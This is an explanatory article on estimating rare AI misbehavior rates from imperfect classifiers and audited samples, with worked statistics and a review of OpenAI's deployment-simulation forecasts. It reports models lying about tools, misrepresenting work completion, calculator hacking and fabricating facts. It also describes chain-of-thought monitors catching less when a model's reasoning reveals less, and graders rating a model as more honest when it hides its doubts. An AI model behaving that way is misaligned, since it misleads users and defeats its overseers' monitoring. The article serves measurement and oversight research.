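# Estimating rare AI misbehavior rates from imperfect classifiers and audited samples

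## Why rare misbehavior is hard to count

AI developers and outside researchers often want to know how common a bad behavior is in ordinary use. For example, they might want to know in what share of conversations a model lies about having run a search or claims to have finished work it never did. That share is usually very small. Epidemiologists face a similar statistical problem when they use imperfect tests to estimate how many people carry a rare disease, and so do manufacturing inspectors when they estimate the share of defective parts. Much of the mathematics comes from those two fields.

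Researchers start with a log of conversations between users and a model, often a million or more, and a written definition of the behavior they want to count. Definitions can be quite specific. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked twenty categories of misbehavior in OpenAI's GPT-5 series of models, including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. A classifier, also called a grader or a judge, scores every conversation against the definition. It is usually a second language model with the definition written into its instructions. People can then audit some of the conversations, which means reading them and deciding for themselves whether the behavior occurred. Audits cover only a tiny part of the log because people are slow and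 privacy rules may keep them out of much of it.

Published rates can be well below 1%. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues reported rates from about 2 to about 322 per 100,000 replies, depending on the category. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran classifiers over 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in 0.076% of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. This last figure describes users' condition rather than model misbehavior, but the measurement problem is the same. OpenAI warned that because such events are so rare, small differences in method can noticeably change the reported numbers.

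### A worked example

Suppose 100 conversations in a log of one million contain the behavior. The prevalence, meaning the true share of conversations with the behavior, is 0.01%. In practice, nobody knows this number, so it has to be estimated.

Now add a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate, so 99% here. By most standards this is a good classifier. Its results look like this:

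| | Behavior present | Behavior absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 bad conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, producing 9,999 false alarms, or about 111 for every bad conversation it catches. The flagged rate, the share of all conversations that the classifier flags, is 1.009%, about 100 times the true rate of 0.01%. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain the behavior, is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%.

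The general formula for precision is Bayes' rule. Write p for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The same rule is easier to see in odds. Before anyone looks at the classifier's output, the odds that a given conversation is bad are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 90. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds are still only 90 to 9,999 because they started so low. Psychologists call neglecting the starting odds the base-rate fallacy.

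Real detectors have this problem even at prevalences much higher than 0.01%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical actions before a model carries them out, assumed a prevalence of 8%. It required only 70% precision and allowed up to 25% of cases to be missed, but none of the tested models balanced the two well enough for reliable use. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of academic citations, assumed that 2% of citations were bad. At that rate, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags were false.

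The classifier flags s × p of the log correctly and f × (1 − p) of it wrongly, and the flagged rate is the sum of the two. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the relative error of that sum as approximately f/p − (1 − s + f). In the example, the first term is 100 and the second is 0.11, so false positives inflate the flagged rate and missed cases hardly affect it. A classifier with perfect sensitivity would have a flagged rate of 1.010% instead of 1.009%, and one that missed more than half of the bad conversations would have a rate of about 1.004%.

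The flagged rate therefore carries very little information about the behavior. If misbehavior doubles from 100 conversations to 200, the flagged rate rises from 1.009% to 1.018%. An increase in the false-positive rate from 1.00% to 1.01% would have almost the same effect, even if the model's behavior didn't change.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that false alarms on a content platform are rarely innocent material. Experts who check them mostly find borderline items, so a series inflated by false alarms still tracks something users dislike. A platform can use that series to monitor general quality, but not to estimate how often the defined behavior occurs, and the paper treats borderline items as measurement error.

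For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could raise only 90 false alarms alongside the 90 true cases it catches. Across 999,900 harmless conversations, that is a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, which is 111 times lower than the rate in the example, assuming sensitivity stays at 90%.

### What AUROC and accuracy leave out

Most classifiers give each conversation a score, and an engineer picks a threshold above which a conversation is flagged. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Developers usually summarize a classifier by the area under this curve, the AUROC, rather than by its false-positive rate at one threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad conversation gets a higher score than a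 randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but precision does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much this matters for detecting AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879. At the threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks in 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision fell to 0.4%. By the same arithmetic, its precision at the running example's prevalence of 0.01% would be about 0.04%, or one true case in 2,500 flags. Another detector's AUROC was only modestly higher, at 0.936, but its precision at 2% prevalence was 23.8%, about three times as high, though it caught only 68% of attacks.

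Even a classifier with an AUROC very close to 1 may be too inaccurate to count rare misbehavior. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are bad, and the scores of bad and harmless conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. A classifier with 90% sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate then has an AUROC of about 0.995. If an engineer raises the threshold until half of the conversations it flags are bad, it catches only 36 of the 100. The false-positive rate at that threshold is under 0.004%, and the part of the ROC curve below that rate contributes almost nothing to the total area.

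AUROC describes how well a classifier's scores separate two groups, and it does so at any prevalence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore finds no grounds to call it misleading for rare events. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) similarly rejects the common claim that AUROC is "optimistic" when cases are rare, because its probabilistic meaning doesn't depend on class balance. *HALLMARK* makes the related observation that a ranking of tools by detection rate and false-positive rate carries over to any prevalence, while precision does not. The mistake is to treat AUROC, which describes ranking, as a measure of how well a classifier can count rare cases. The informative figures for counting are the sensitivity at a stated, very low false-positive rate and the prevalence at which the classifier will be used.

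Accuracy, the share of all conversations that the classifier labels correctly, is a worse measure. The classifier in the running example has an accuracy of 98.999%, while a program that flags nothing scores 99.99%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus, notes that the majority class dominates accuracy when disease is rare. It adds that balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, can also overstate usefulness, because a low false-positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. The example's classifier has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%.

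### What people can find on their own

If the classifier is this unreliable, the developer could instead have people read a random sample of conversations. Reading 10,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 500 hours, and with a prevalence of 0.01%, the reviewers should expect to find one true case.

If 1 in 10,000 records in a large log contains misbehavior, a team that audits 10,000 records at random has a 37% chance of finding no cases, a 37% chance of finding one, and an 18% chance of finding two. Three teams doing identical work on the same log could therefore easily report prevalences of zero, 0.01% and 0.02%. For this reason, a report needs to include a confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%.

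The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks teach, is the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works poorly for rare events. With no cases found, the standard error is zero and the interval is just the point zero. With one case in 10,000, the lower end is negative. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that a larger sample does not always make the interval more reliable. For a true proportion of 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains the truth 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592. The drop occurs because the interval for a sample of 592 with exactly one case ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of such samples have exactly one case.

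Statisticians have three standard replacements. The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the prevalence at which a count at or below the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the prevalence at which a count at or above it would. The Wilson interval keeps the bell-curve approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate prevalence rather than from the observed proportion. It contains every prevalence p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed proportion, where n is the number of conversations the reviewers read. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior equivalent to seeing half a case and half a non-case, updates on the audit, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

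Applied to an audit of 10,000 conversations, they give these ranges, in cases per million (the true value in the running example is 100):

| Cases found | Observed rate | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 369 | 0 to 384 | 0 to 251 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.5 to 557 | 18 to 566 | 11 to 467 |
| 2 | 200 | 24 to 722 | 55 to 729 | 42 to 641 |

All of these ranges contain the true rate, but they are too wide to be much use. With one case found, even the narrowest spans a factor of about 30. The choice of method also matters, even with 10,000 observations. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer and find the two very similar above that, but at these prevalences their lower ends differ severalfold. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, Bai and Lam (2023) compared the standard Wald,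 Wilson and exact intervals when the probability may be arbitrarily small. They found that only the exact interval always achieves its stated confidence level, though it is wider than necessary. Wilson comes close but has no such guarantee. The exact interval seems the better default for a safety claim, where an upper limit that is too low is the more serious error.

The Jeffreys prior also helps when comparing rates by their ratio, which is impossible if one of them is zero. Williams and colleagues therefore replace a count of K in N with (K + ½)/(N + 1). An audit of 10,000 samples that finds no cases then gives a point estimate of 0.005%. The added half case is a convention that keeps the ratio finite, and with counts this low it accounts for much or all of the estimate.

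When reviewers find no misbehavior, as is common, they can bound its prevalence with the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication. It works because the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Ten thousand clean conversations therefore rule out only prevalences above 0.03%. (The table has 0.0369% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on the upper side.) To rule out prevalences above 0.01%, reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations and find no misbehavior.

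Estimating a prevalence requires reading far more conversations than bounding it. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin of error should be a fraction of the proportion itself, since a margin of one percentage point is fine for a proportion of 40% but far too large for one of 0.01%. They suggest a margin between 10% and 50% of the proportion. The required sample size is about 1.96² × (1 − p) / (e² × p), where p is the proportion and e is the relative margin. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a margin of plus or minus 50% requires about 150,000 conversations, 20% requires 960,000, and 10% requires 3.8 million, nearly four times the whole log. The relative precision depends on the number of true cases in the sample, which is about 15 for the 50% margin and 96 for the 20% margin. Bai and Lam express this as a scaling law in which the relative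 width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases found.

All of these intervals also assume that every label is right. They describe the luck of the draw and nothing else.

### Knowing the false-positive rate

The rule of three also applies to a classifier's false-positive rate. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes the case of James Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Laboratories had screened 13,000 newborns with the new test and had never seen a positive. If the false-positive rate was zero, as the record suggested, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it was 1 in 13,000, the chance that she had it was 4.9%. If it was 3 in 13,000, the upper limit by the rule of three, the chance was 1.7%. The record was compatible with all three rates. Lowering the test's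 assumed sensitivity from 100% to 90% made much less difference, reducing the 4.9% chance only to 4.5%.

Smith and colleagues got a single answer, 5.3%, by adding a prior judgment about how often tests of this kind err. Other reasonable priors gave different answers. Casey turned out to be healthy.

To show with 95% confidence that a classifier's false-positive rate is no higher than 0.009%, a developer would have to run it on more than 33,000 conversations known to be harmless without it flagging any. A validation set of a few hundred examples, even if carefully labeled, is too small to show whether the classifier's precision on the live log is 50% or 1%.

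### Three approaches to the estimate

Human review combined with a classifier works better than either alone. In the example, a reviewer would expect to find 0.1 true cases in a random thousand conversations, but about nine in a random thousand flagged ones. Reading only flagged conversations is still not enough, because a team that read all 10,089 would find 90 cases but learn nothing about the ten among the 989,911 unflagged conversations.

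The simplest approach in use is to freeze the classifier and report its flagged rate uncorrected. Williams and colleagues do this, and state that their rates come from fixed procedures that may be imperfect. A second approach measures the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate on labeled examples, then solves for the prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* does this with the Rogan-Gladen correction. A third approach, which includes prediction-powered inference, draws a random audit sample from the log itself and uses the human labels to correct the classifier's labels on the rest.

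The choice of method depends largely on which assumptions one is willing to make. A raw flagged rate is close to the true rate only when false alarms are few compared with true cases, though it may still be useful for comparisons if the error rates stay constant. Correcting the flagged rate requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. In the running example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in that estimate is as large as the prevalence itself, so the correction depends heavily on whether error rates measured on a test set also hold for live traffic. Random audits avoid that assumption but take more reading time, so it matters where they are directed, and they assume that reviewers judge correctly. With any method, someone still has to decide what to count (single replies, conversations or users), how to tell a real change from noise after a model update, and how much accuracy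 to give up for users' privacy.

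## Reporting the rate a fixed classifier gives

The simplest of the three approaches is to freeze one classifier and publish the share of a uniform random sample of traffic that it flags. In the running example, this gives 1.009% when the true rate is 0.01%, so the method needs justification.

The first argument for reporting this rate is that a language model can grade hundreds of thousands of conversations without anyone reading them, and can do the same for the next model. With samples that large, sampling error is small. A flagged rate of 35 per 100,000 in a sample of 700,000 means about 245 flags, which gives a margin of error of about 12%. Human reviewers would have to read all 700,000 conversations to match that.

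The second argument is that most decisions about a model are comparisons. A developer about to release a model mainly wants to know whether it lies more often than the one it replaces. If the same classifier scores both models and misses 40% of true cases for each, it still gives the right ratio between their rates, as long as it raises no false alarms.

Correcting the classifier's rate can also introduce error, because any mistake in the estimated error rates carries over into the corrected rate. If a developer updates those estimates between two releases, the published rate can change even though the model's behavior didn't. With a fixed procedure, the developer has nothing to adjust after seeing the results.

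A classifier is fixed only if the written definition of the behavior, the grading model, its instructions, its reasoning limit, and how much of the conversation it receives all stay the same.

### How OpenAI used fixed graders to test forecasts

The most developed example is the deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues, which tried to forecast, before a new model's release, how often it would misbehave. They sampled user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the old model and kept each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the prefix). The new model wrote the next reply, and graders labeled it. After release, the same graders labeled real replies from the new model, so the team could compare each forecast with the observed rate.

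The graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking with a separate set of instructions for each behavior. For the misalignment categories, they could also read the new model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before replying. Of the 20 categories used for GPT-5.4, 11 covered disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine were mostly about deceiving the user or dodging the task. The data consisted of about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

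The sample was drawn uniformly from a filtered log that excluded business customers, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvements. The published rates therefore apply only to the remaining conversations.

The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set, which the team made without seeing the outcomes but not strictly before the release.

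### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 category-model pairs, forecast and realized rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale, where an error by a factor of two counts equally for rare and common behaviors. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. It also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

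The GPT-5.4 results varied a lot between categories. These are some of them, in flags per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
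| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly. It forecast a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation method with two alternatives, one of which was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluation, a set of real prompts that had previously provoked misbehavior. It exists only for disallowed content. Across three model releases, there were 13 cases in which a content category's observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six failures for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the evaluation had found no cases for either model. Without the extremism comparisons, the simulation was right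 in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, so the simulation still looks better, but by a smaller margin.

The other alternative was to use the previous model's rate, assuming that nothing would change. The team's registered test scores each forecast by how likely it made the observed count. On that test, the simulation did no better overall than the previous rate (p = 0.66), though it was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Two common categories dominate the result, because the simulation gained a great deal on lying about tools and lost slightly more on fabricated facts. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat the previous rate in 8 of 11 categories, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

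A correlation as high as 0.91 is easy to reach here because some behaviors are more than 100 times as common as others. Any method that separates the common behaviors from the rare ones will correlate well with the observed rates. Calculated from the published figures for the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the log-scale correlation with the observed rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

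The calculator hacking error seems to have come from the simulation rather than the grader. The team replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live traffic, which removed any difference in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors remained, so the cause was probably a mismatch between the test environment and the live product. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team could work this out only because the graders stayed the same throughout, which ruled out a change in grading as a third possible cause.

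### What the agreement does not test

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 30 harmless replies per 100,000 and the behavior it is meant to detect never occurs. The simulation and the live traffic would both give a rate of 30 per 100,000, so the forecast would match the measured outcome exactly even though the true rate is zero.

The first limitation Williams and colleagues list is that accurate measurement needs accurate graders. They reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model. They don't report a sensitivity or false-positive rate for any of these graders.

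A companion experiment offers a somewhat better test. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed five OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Within each category, they ranked the models by flagged rate on WildChat and again by flagged rate in live traffic. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 across categories. Large differences between categories can't explain the correlation, because each ranking covers only one category. The graders must be responding to something that differs between models and persists across two quite different sets of conversations. That is probably real misbehavior, though it could also be a stylistic habit that triggers false positives.

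Sheahan and Carroll also used a judge built on an OpenAI model to look for misalignment of any kind in replies from 15 models by four companies. When they switched to a judge built on o3, an older OpenAI model, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which of the two judges they used. But both judges were built on OpenAI models and may well make the same mistakes. Sheahan and Carroll worry that the judge favored OpenAI's models.

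### Keeping the classifier fixed

Classifiers rarely stay fixed for long, and rates for two models can't be compared if they come from different versions of the classifier. When Williams and colleagues compared models on Challenging Prompts, they had to recompute GPT-5's rates because the graders had changed since OpenAI published the original rates. Recomputing is the right remedy, but it works only if the developer has kept the old model's replies.

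OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 and planned to check them against live rates. According to its system card for GPT-5.6, by then it had changed the simulation pipeline so much that the live rates were no longer fully comparable with the forecasts, and it concluded that a fair check wasn't feasible. For GPT-5.6 it instead compared simulations of the two models, both run through the new pipeline. Some of the pipeline's distortions should then affect both simulations equally, which is the same argument that supports a fixed classifier.

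There are good reasons to change a classifier. Calculator hacking, for example, appeared with GPT-5.1, and no existing grader checked for it. If a developer never updates its graders, its rates will stay comparable over time but cover only older problems. The sensible compromise is to run the old and new versions on at least one shared sample and publish both rates.

### False alarms shrink the differences between models

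The argument about shared errors is only half right, and a little algebra shows which half. With p, s and f as before (prevalence, sensitivity and the false-positive rate), the flagged rate q is:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

If there are no false alarms, f is zero and q is s × p. A model that misbehaves twice as often as another then has exactly twice the flagged rate, whatever the sensitivity, because s cancels out of the ratio.

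False alarms don't cancel, because they add roughly the same amount to both rates. Suppose prevalence is multiplied by k and the classifier's error rates stay the same. Dividing the new flagged rate by the old one gives:

new q / old q = 1 + (k − 1) × w, where w = (s − f) × p / old q

For rare behaviors and any reasonable classifier, w is almost identical to the classifier's precision before the change. So the flagged rate shows only a fraction of the true relative change, and that fraction is the precision:

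| Precision before the change | Flagged rate if true cases double | Flagged rate if true cases disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | up 90% | down 90% |
| 50% | up 50% | down 50% |
| 10% | up 10% | down 10% |
| 0.9% (running example) | up 0.9% | down 0.9% |

In the running example, the rise from 1.009% to 1.018% amounts to 89 extra flags on top of about 10,000. If the two models have separate logs of a million conversations each, the difference between their flag counts has a standard error of about 142 from chance alone, so the effect of the doubling would be too small to detect.

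Subtracting one flag rate from another removes the constant f, but the result is s − f times the true difference, so missed cases shrink it. Those 89 extra flags stand for 100 extra bad conversations.

A constant rate of false alarms pulls ratios between flagged rates toward one, so a large change in the flagged rate implies a true change at least as large. The flagged rate of lying about tools rose 3.2-fold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. If only half of the flags on GPT-5.2 were correct, the true increase was 5.4-fold. A flat flagged rate is much weaker evidence, since it may mean that nothing changed or that the classifier is too imprecise to show a change. This matters for fabricated facts, the most common category in the GPT-5.4 results, because OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that its judge for that category has lower precision.

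All of this assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, which may not be true of newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged Astra for seriously misaligned actions 34 times and Sol 73 times, a drop of 53%. The monitor judges the model's chain of thought, and the same card reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about its misbehavior than earlier models' did. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 37% of Astra's, it would have produced the same numbers with no change in behavior, so we can't tell from the flag counts alone how much of the drop is real. The monitor's catch rate probably didn't fall that far, because the card also reports that many highly destructive actions are incriminating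 enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll removed the entire chain of thought in the WildChat experiment, which gives some idea of how much the graders rely on it. The average error of the forecasts for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact. The grader for that category would presumably rate a model as more honest if the model stopped writing down its doubts.

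### A low flagged rate limits the false-positive rate

The running example's classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, or 1,000 per 100,000. OpenAI's graders must have a much lower false positive rate, because they flag far fewer than 1,000 per 100,000 replies in total.

The formula for q makes this exact. As long as the classifier is more likely to flag a true case than a harmless one, s − f is positive, and the term (s − f) × p can't be negative. It follows that:

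f ≤ q

A grader that flags 5 replies per 100,000 has a false-positive rate of at most 5 per 100,000, or 0.005%. This bound requires no labels and no assumptions about how common the behavior is. Sampling noise loosens the bound slightly. In a sample of 700,000 replies, that rate is 35 flags, and a 95% interval around that count extends to about 7 per 100,000.

By the rule of three, showing with a validation set that the false-positive rate is below 5 per 100,000 would take 60,000 harmless conversations with no flags. Here the log already provides that limit. Half of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories had observed rates below 20 per 100,000, so those graders raise false alarms at most one-fiftieth as often as the classifier in the running example. Dismissing these rates by assuming a 1% false-positive rate is therefore an arithmetic mistake.

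Comparing models can tighten the limit further. The grader for lying about tools flagged 65.0 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.2, so its false-positive rate on that model was at most 65.0 per 100,000. If the same limit holds for GPT-5.4, false positives account for at most 65.0 of that model's 206.8 flags per 100,000, and at least about 69% of the flags are correct. This again assumes that the grader makes similar errors on both models, which may not be true. If GPT-5.4 uses tools more often, for instance, the grader has more chances to misread what a tool returned.

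For a single model, though, the cap has no such implication for precision. It shows that false alarms are rare compared with all replies, but precision depends on how common false alarms are compared with true cases, which may be rarer still. OpenAI's coding monitor has a top severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, only false alarms have triggered that level. Its flagged rate is close to zero, so its false-positive rate must be too, but its precision on real traffic so far is zero.

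The cap also has no bearing on missed cases. All of the following situations would produce a flagged rate of 5 per 100,000:

| Correct flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Sensitivity | True rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 50 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 90% | 0.6 |

The true rate varies by a factor of 90 across the rows of this table, but the flagged rate is the same in every row. The published figure happens to be exactly right in the third row because there are as many false alarms as missed cases.

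A developer who knows something about sensitivity can rule out some of these rows. Correct flags can't outnumber all flags, so s × p ≤ q, and the true rate is at most q / s. If the grader catches at least half of true cases, a flagged rate of 5 per 100,000 means a true rate of at most 10 per 100,000. That upper limit is often the most important number for a safety claim, and it holds however many of the flags are false.

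Precision is fairly quick to check when flags are this rare. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flagged conversation could read all 35 from a sample of 700,000 in under two hours. Sensitivity is far harder to check, because the missed cases are among the other 699,965 conversations.

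## Correcting the rate with known error rates

A developer who knows a classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate can do better than publish the raw flagged rate. Rearranging the flagged-rate equation, q = f + (s − f) × p, gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Subtracting f removes the false alarms, and dividing by s − f corrects for the missed cases. In the running example, (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) equals 0.01%, the true rate.

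Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The Rogan-Gladen estimator works only if s is greater than f. If the two are equal, the classifier flags bad and harmless conversations equally often, so its flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

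Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that anyone who uses a language model as a judge should apply the same correction. The raw rate is too high for outcomes whose true rate is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low for more common ones. For the running example's classifier, this threshold is 9%, so the flagged rate overstates the true rate of any behavior rarer than that.

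### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The formula is exact only if s and f are exact, and someone has to estimate them. The usual way is to run the classifier on a calibration set, a collection of conversations that people have already labeled. Suppose the calibration set has m₀ harmless conversations and m₁ bad ones, and the log has n conversations. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

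[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

Each term is the sampling variance of one estimated rate, weighted by how much an error in that rate changes the corrected rate. When p is tiny, (1 − p)² is almost 1, so an error in f passes into the corrected rate at full size. An error in s has only a proportional effect, so overstating sensitivity by a tenth lowers the estimate by about a tenth. With a million conversations in the log and a calibration set of 1,000 harmless conversations and 100 bad ones, the false-positive term is about 1,000 times as large as the log term and about a million times as large as the sensitivity term.

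Taking the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors causes the same trouble near zero as the Wald interval. Lang and Reiczigel published a better interval in 2014. They first add one correct and one incorrect result to each half of the calibration set, and about two flagged and two unflagged conversations to the log. A classifier with no errors on 50 harmless conversations therefore gets an f of 1/52 instead of zero. They recalculate the estimate and its variance from these adjusted counts, move the center of the interval by

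2 × 1.96² × [ p × s(1 − s)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − p) × f(1 − f)/(m₀ + 2) ]

and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 30%, 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels. It contained the truth close to 95% of the time, whatever the true rate.

They recommend that evaluators always report the corrected rate with this interval. They also recommend running a small pilot, then labeling harmless and bad examples in a ratio of about (1/q − 1) × √(f / (1 − s)), which is 31 to one in the running example. That rule assumes a judge accurate enough for the flagged rate to be close to the prevalence. The judge in the running example isn't that accurate, and minimizing the variance directly gives about 3,300 to one. The difference has little effect because at least 97% of the labels go to harmless conversations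 either way.

Being able to choose the mix of bad and harmless conversations in a calibration set helps when the behavior is rare. Sensitivity depends only on the bad conversations and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones, so half of the set can be misbehavior even if only 0.01% of the log is. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the two mixes differ, provided the classifier has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on the calibration set and the log, which may not hold for live traffic.

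They also ask whether it would be better to skip the classifier and use the same number of human labels on a random sample. Their formula implies that a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity beats the random sample only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both figures are 99%, the range widens to about 1% to 99%. None of the seven classifiers they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough to beat the random sample, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

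### The correction at a prevalence of 0.01%

Suppose a developer runs the example's classifier on 1,000 conversations known to be harmless and it wrongly flags 10. The estimated false-positive rate is 1%, and the corrected prevalence is 0.01%. Both match the true values only by luck. The exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, and putting those limits into the formula gives a prevalence from −0.93% to 0.59%. If the classifier also caught 90 of 100 known bad conversations, the Lang-Reiczigel interval for the prevalence is 0 to 0.62%, with an upper end about 60 times the true rate.

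A few errors more or fewer change the answer completely:

| False alarms among 1,000 harmless conversations | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57% |
| 9 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 11 | −0.10% |
| 15 | −0.55% |

All of these counts are unsurprising when the true false-positive rate is 1%. The chance of a count of 11 or more, which makes the estimate negative, is about 42%. Analysts often report a negative estimate as zero. This is reasonable for one behavior, but it makes an average over many behaviors too high because it shrinks underestimates and leaves overestimates unchanged.

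The same amount of reading would be more informative without the classifier. If the developer read 1,000 conversations drawn at random from the log and found no misbehavior, the exact interval would put the upper limit on the prevalence at 0.37%, which is lower than the limit the correction gives.

To pin the prevalence to within half its value, or plus or minus 0.005 percentage points, the developer would need

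m₀ = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / [(s − f)² × 0.00005²] ≈ 19 million

labeled harmless conversations, or about 960,000 hours of reading at three minutes each. Random reading needs only about 150,000 conversations.

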